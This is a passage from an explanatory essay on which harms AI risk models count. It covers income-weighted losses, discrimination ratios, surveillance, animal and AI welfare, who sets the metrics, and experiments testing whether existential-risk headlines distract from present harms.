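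But nobody knows how fast such harm builds up. If the yearly increase were 2% instead of 10%, the 40-year risk would be about 0.6%, not much more than without AI. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that accumulating harm is too complex to predict by arguing that real societies are complex too. She proposes monitoring and computer simulations of how disruptions spread, but leaves the simulations to future work. She also responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble in one region can quickly become global, but weaker evidence that the result would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

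*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests a more modest way to include slow harm, by asking how existing AI systems change the risks that researchers already study. For example, a modeller could estimate how much AI-made propaganda raises the yearly chance of nuclear war. The paper mostly leaves out AI's benefits, so it can't show whether the net effect is harmful.

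Expert ratings partly cover slow harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated that, even with pragmatic measures, there was an 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment by 2030 and a 12% chance from environmental harm. The researchers warn, however, that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a gradual social change that is just as catastrophic.

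### Losses of rich and poor people

A total in dollars doesn't show who loses the money. For example, one fraud might take $50,000 from each of 100 people who earn $500,000 a year, while another takes $2,000 from each of 1,000 people who earn $20,000. Every victim loses a tenth of a year's income, and the second fraud has ten times as many victims. But the first costs $5 million and the second $2 million, so a model that measures harm in dollars counts the first as two and a half times as harmful.

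Economists can correct for this with distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when a poorer person loses it. A common formula is

weight = (reference income ÷ victim's income)^η

where η (the Greek letter eta) expresses how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 0, all dollars count equally. If η is 1, a dollar counts ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income. The table uses a reference income of $50,000.

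| Value of η | Fraud against rich victims | Fraud against poor victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $2 million |
| 1 | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| 1.3 | $0.25 million | $6.6 million |

The British Treasury's guidance on public spending has used an η of 1.3. The order of these two frauds reverses once η exceeds about 0.28, so people can rank them without agreeing on its exact value.

SaferAI's cyber models and the estimate of $67.9 billion in added cybercrime both count dollars without weighting them by victims' incomes. Weighting them would require worldwide data on those incomes, which the American and British surveys behind the $500 billion baseline can't supply. Business losses are also hard to weight, because the right weight depends on who bears them. When a company pays a ransom, the cost might fall on its shareholders, on customers through higher prices, or on workers through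 lower wages.

The same problem affects thresholds. Raman and colleagues observe that infrastructure damage a rich country could afford might be catastrophic elsewhere. An attack that destroyed $900 million of property in a country with a $5 billion economy would cause losses equal to 18% of a year's output, yet it would fall below California's $1 billion threshold. A threshold set as a share of national income would count it. But it would also treat a small loss in a tiny country as equal to an enormous one in a large country, so a modeller would still need to report how many people each disaster affected.

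### Harms to rights

Distributional weights adjust only the losses a model already counts, so they can't correct for harms it leaves out. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a broader complaint about research priorities. They wrote that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate for both present and future dangers.

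Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, explains that a sociotechnical approach places the risks of an AI system within the wider social systems to which the technology belongs. For a modeller, this would mean that the harm from a hiring program depends on how many employers use it as well as on its error rate. If every large employer in a city uses the program, it does more harm than if only one does, because the people it wrongly rejects have fewer other places to apply.

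Most catastrophe models leave out discrimination, even though it can be counted. Raman and colleagues propose comparing how often an AI system gives different groups a good outcome, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicating that any disparity is small. If a hiring program assesses 500,000 people from each of two groups and selects 20% of one group and 14% of the other for interview, the ratio is 0.7. At the higher rate, another 30,000 people in the second group would have got an interview, a harm that a model counting only deaths or stolen money would leave out.

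The ratio needs to be reported with a count, because it would also be 0.7 if the program had assessed only 500 people from each group. It can also hide discrimination within a group, which is why Raman and colleagues insist on checking combinations of characteristics. A program that accepts 20% of men and 18% of women has a ratio of 0.9, which looks acceptable even if the program accepts only 8% of women over 50.

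The harm from surveillance is harder to measure. A modeller can count the people a government watches, but much of the harm consists of things people stop doing, such as attending a protest or criticising an official, and there is no record of these. Kasirzadeh notes that people may change their behaviour because they believe somebody could be watching, whether or not anybody is.

Even with a reliable count of rights violations, a modeler must still decide how much each one should weigh against a death or a dollar. Treating a right as a limit, instead of weighing it against benefits, avoids that question. For example, a company could reject any plan that fails its discrimination test, however much money or time the plan saves. Raman and colleagues take roughly this position on the worst risks, which they say no benefit can justify. The approach is simple and hard to manipulate with optimistic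 forecasts of benefits, but it is blunt, because a plan fails the test with a ratio of 0.79 but passes with 0.81.

The main cyberattack models and California's definition of catastrophe leave out harms to rights, but the Delphi study's scale includes several kinds. Raman and colleagues set out thresholds for discrimination and mass unemployment as well as for weapons. They warn that relying only on probabilistic risk assessment can lead to a "one-sided focus" on dangers with meaningful probability estimates.

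### Who chooses the outcomes

Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts an organisation emphasises, which people it consults and how it measures success. Whoever does the planning therefore greatly influences the final number before anyone estimates a probability.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres distrust the people who have done much of this planning for AI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and they connect those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people pursuing a utopian future build unsafe technology that harms marginalised people. They also argue that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because a test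 needs a defined purpose. They would prefer developers to build tools for specific tasks.

Modellers can use the argument about testing whatever they think of the history, because the harm from a program that sorts job applications is much easier to define than the harm from a system with no stated use. The history is weaker evidence about which metrics to use, since human extinction would be terrible even if the first people to model it had objectionable reasons for doing so.

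In *Democratising Risk* (2021), existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise an influential "techno-utopian approach" to their field for relying on moral views that do not represent humanity, using ambiguous definitions and mixing the study of extinction with longtermist ethics. On some definitions, never reaching an advanced technological future is an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts such a definition might support dangerous measures to prevent stagnation that other people would find tolerable. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how humanity could die out from the question of which futures would be good. They also want a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations.

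The Delphi study somewhat supports the complaint about a narrow group. Of its experts, 79% were from Europe or North America, where fewer than a fifth of the world's people live, and 68% were men. The experts judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks. But the public had no vote, because participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was not fully representative.

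Raman and colleagues' work shows that consultation can change the list of harms. Their November 2024 draft set thresholds only for malicious uses of AI. After feedback from workshops with people from universities, industry, government and civil society, the February 2025 version also covered harms such as large-scale discrimination and job losses. Environmental harm was still outside its scope.

It is less clear how to involve people who don't work on AI. A Stanford Ethics in Society account of a workshop that Lazar helped organise calls community advocacy groups a notable omission from much AI safety work, but leaves their precise role open. One sensible approach would be to ask specialists how likely each harm is and ask the public how much weight it should get. Knowing how a virus spreads doesn't give someone special authority to say how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. A public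 panel could still neglect minorities, and some people who might be harmed can't attend a meeting.

### Animals and AI systems

A model that measures harm in dollars counts farm animals as property. If hackers switched off the ventilation in poultry sheds and a million chickens worth $4 each suffocated, the model would record $4 million of damage and no deaths. If toxic waste killed a million wild birds, the model might record no harm at all. Adding a category for environmental damage only partly fixes this. The six-level scale by Wisakanto and colleagues includes lost forests and collapsing ecosystems, so it can count the loss of a habitat but not the suffering of the animals in it.

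The Delphi study did ask about harm to AI systems, with little success. None of the ten kinds of harm on its scale covered harm to AI systems, so the instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Experts found this difficult, and several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view on its importance. The survey listed only human roles and institutions as potentially vulnerable. When experts assigned responsibility, they disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people.

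The researchers left these ratings out of their main charts and cautioned readers not to conclude from the low scores that AI welfare is unimportant. They also think the study probably undercounts risks to animals.

A modeller who added a column for AI systems would also have to decide whether they can suffer and how to count them. Suppose an AI system runs as 100,000 simultaneous copies and there is a 1% chance that it can suffer. The expected number of victims is 1,000 if each copy counts as a separate victim, but 0.01 if all the copies count as one. Since the method of counting can change the answer 100,000-fold, the experts' difficulty with the survey is understandable.

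Definitions of existential risk differ in whose survival they count. Bostrom's refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include machines that people built. Kasirzadeh's refers to humanity, though she calls this a pragmatic choice and says it doesn't diminish the moral significance of other beings. If AI systems replaced every human and then flourished for a million years, that would be an existential catastrophe under her definition but might not be under Bostrom's.

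### Reasons to leave harms out

People who put catastrophe first usually appeal to scale and permanence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns differed from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". He is right about scale, since a 1% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, a far greater harm than that of a hiring program that denies 30,000 people an interview.

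But the size of a harm alone doesn't settle how to spend money. If $10 million could either lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, which saves eight lives on average, or fix the hiring program, reasonable people might disagree about which to fund. Permanence also matters on a smaller scale, because someone wrongly imprisoned never gets those years back, even though society can recover.

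Kasirzadeh argues that some present harms could contribute to a later collapse, which blurs the division between the two kinds of risk. She adds that not all present harms have existential implications. A biased hiring program is wrong even if it never destabilises anything, so a modeller who counted it only as a step towards collapse would undervalue it.

Another defence is that modellers can use a narrow model without claiming that it is complete. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund objects to grouping existential risk with complaints about who appears in AI-generated pictures. But *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. Modellers don't have to settle this dispute, since they can report cyber losses and discrimination separately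 under any definition of safety.

The defence works less well if the model is supposed to guide a decision about a whole AI system. Murray and colleagues themselves say that risk models must represent a sufficiently large part of the possible risks before anyone can use them to decide whether to develop or release an AI model. When a risk model covers less than that, a regulator can compensate with a stricter limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds when an assessment considers fewer types of harm, and Raman and colleagues repeat the recommendation. The regulator would have to guess how much of the total harm the risk model captures. For example, a regulator who would accept $1 billion of expected harm a year, and who guesses that a cyber model captures half of it, could set the limit for that model at $500 million.

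Defenders can also argue that a law about catastrophes doesn't need to cover many present harms because other laws already do. American employers may not discriminate by race or sex, whether a person or a program makes the decision, and European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. How much those laws protect people depends on enforcement, however. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about rules that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate, and a biased hiring program would often lead to that kind of case. A model that compares all the harms and benefits of an AI system also has to include discrimination, even if another agency is responsible for preventing it.

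### Whether talk of extinction draws attention away

A separate complaint is that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the complaint and finds the premises largely unsupported, partly because attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown.

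Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments on 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

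Participants then rated statements about AI's capability to cause different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-value, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses, is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

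| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
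| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, though the effect was weaker when participants used a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that people became less worried about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than existential ones throughout. The only result pointing towards distraction was a fall in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed the usual standard of evidence. The fall did not recur in June, but that experiment had no British participants, so it did not repeat the British half of the test.

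Participants can give both extinction and discrimination a 9, so these ratings don't force them to choose between the two, as a foundation dividing $10 million must. The comparison with people who read no headlines also leaves out a likely source of distraction, that articles about extinction take up space newspapers would otherwise have given to present harms. And reading five headlines is a much weaker influence than working for years in an institution that measures success by reduced catastrophic risk.

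*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence that existential warnings don't distract individuals, but says the experiments don't show whether such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that claim would require following budgets, staff and enforcement over time, and comparing organisations that adopted a focus on catastrophe with similar ones that didn't. The cuts that Lazar and Nelson describe don't test it, since companies might have made them simply to save money.

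The experiments provide even less evidence about risk models, because a modeller can worry a great deal about a harm and still use a metric that leaves it out.

### What a careful reader can correct

Some omissions are faults in the metric that readers of the results can't correct. Someone who sees only a total of $7 million for the two frauds can't tell that poor victims outnumbered rich ones ten to one. Readers also can't recover harm that falls outside the time window or harm to animals the model doesn't count. Only the modeller can fix these omissions, by adding weights, extending the period or including another kind of victim.

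Other complaints are about how people use a result. SaferAI's estimate of cyber losses is no less accurate because AI might also cause unemployment, and a reader who knows what the estimate covers can look elsewhere for evidence about jobs. But it would be a mistake to treat the estimate as the whole risk of releasing a model. The complaint that forecasts of extinction distract people from other harms is also about use. If a funder neglects discrimination after reading such a forecast, rewriting the question about extinction won't help.

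One complaint about these models is that a narrow group chooses which outcomes to count. The group's choices affect the estimate, and often the same people then decide what to do about it. A modeller can at least measure the effect on the estimate by asking a wider group for its own weights and publishing both results. The people making the decision can then see whether it depends on whose weights they use.
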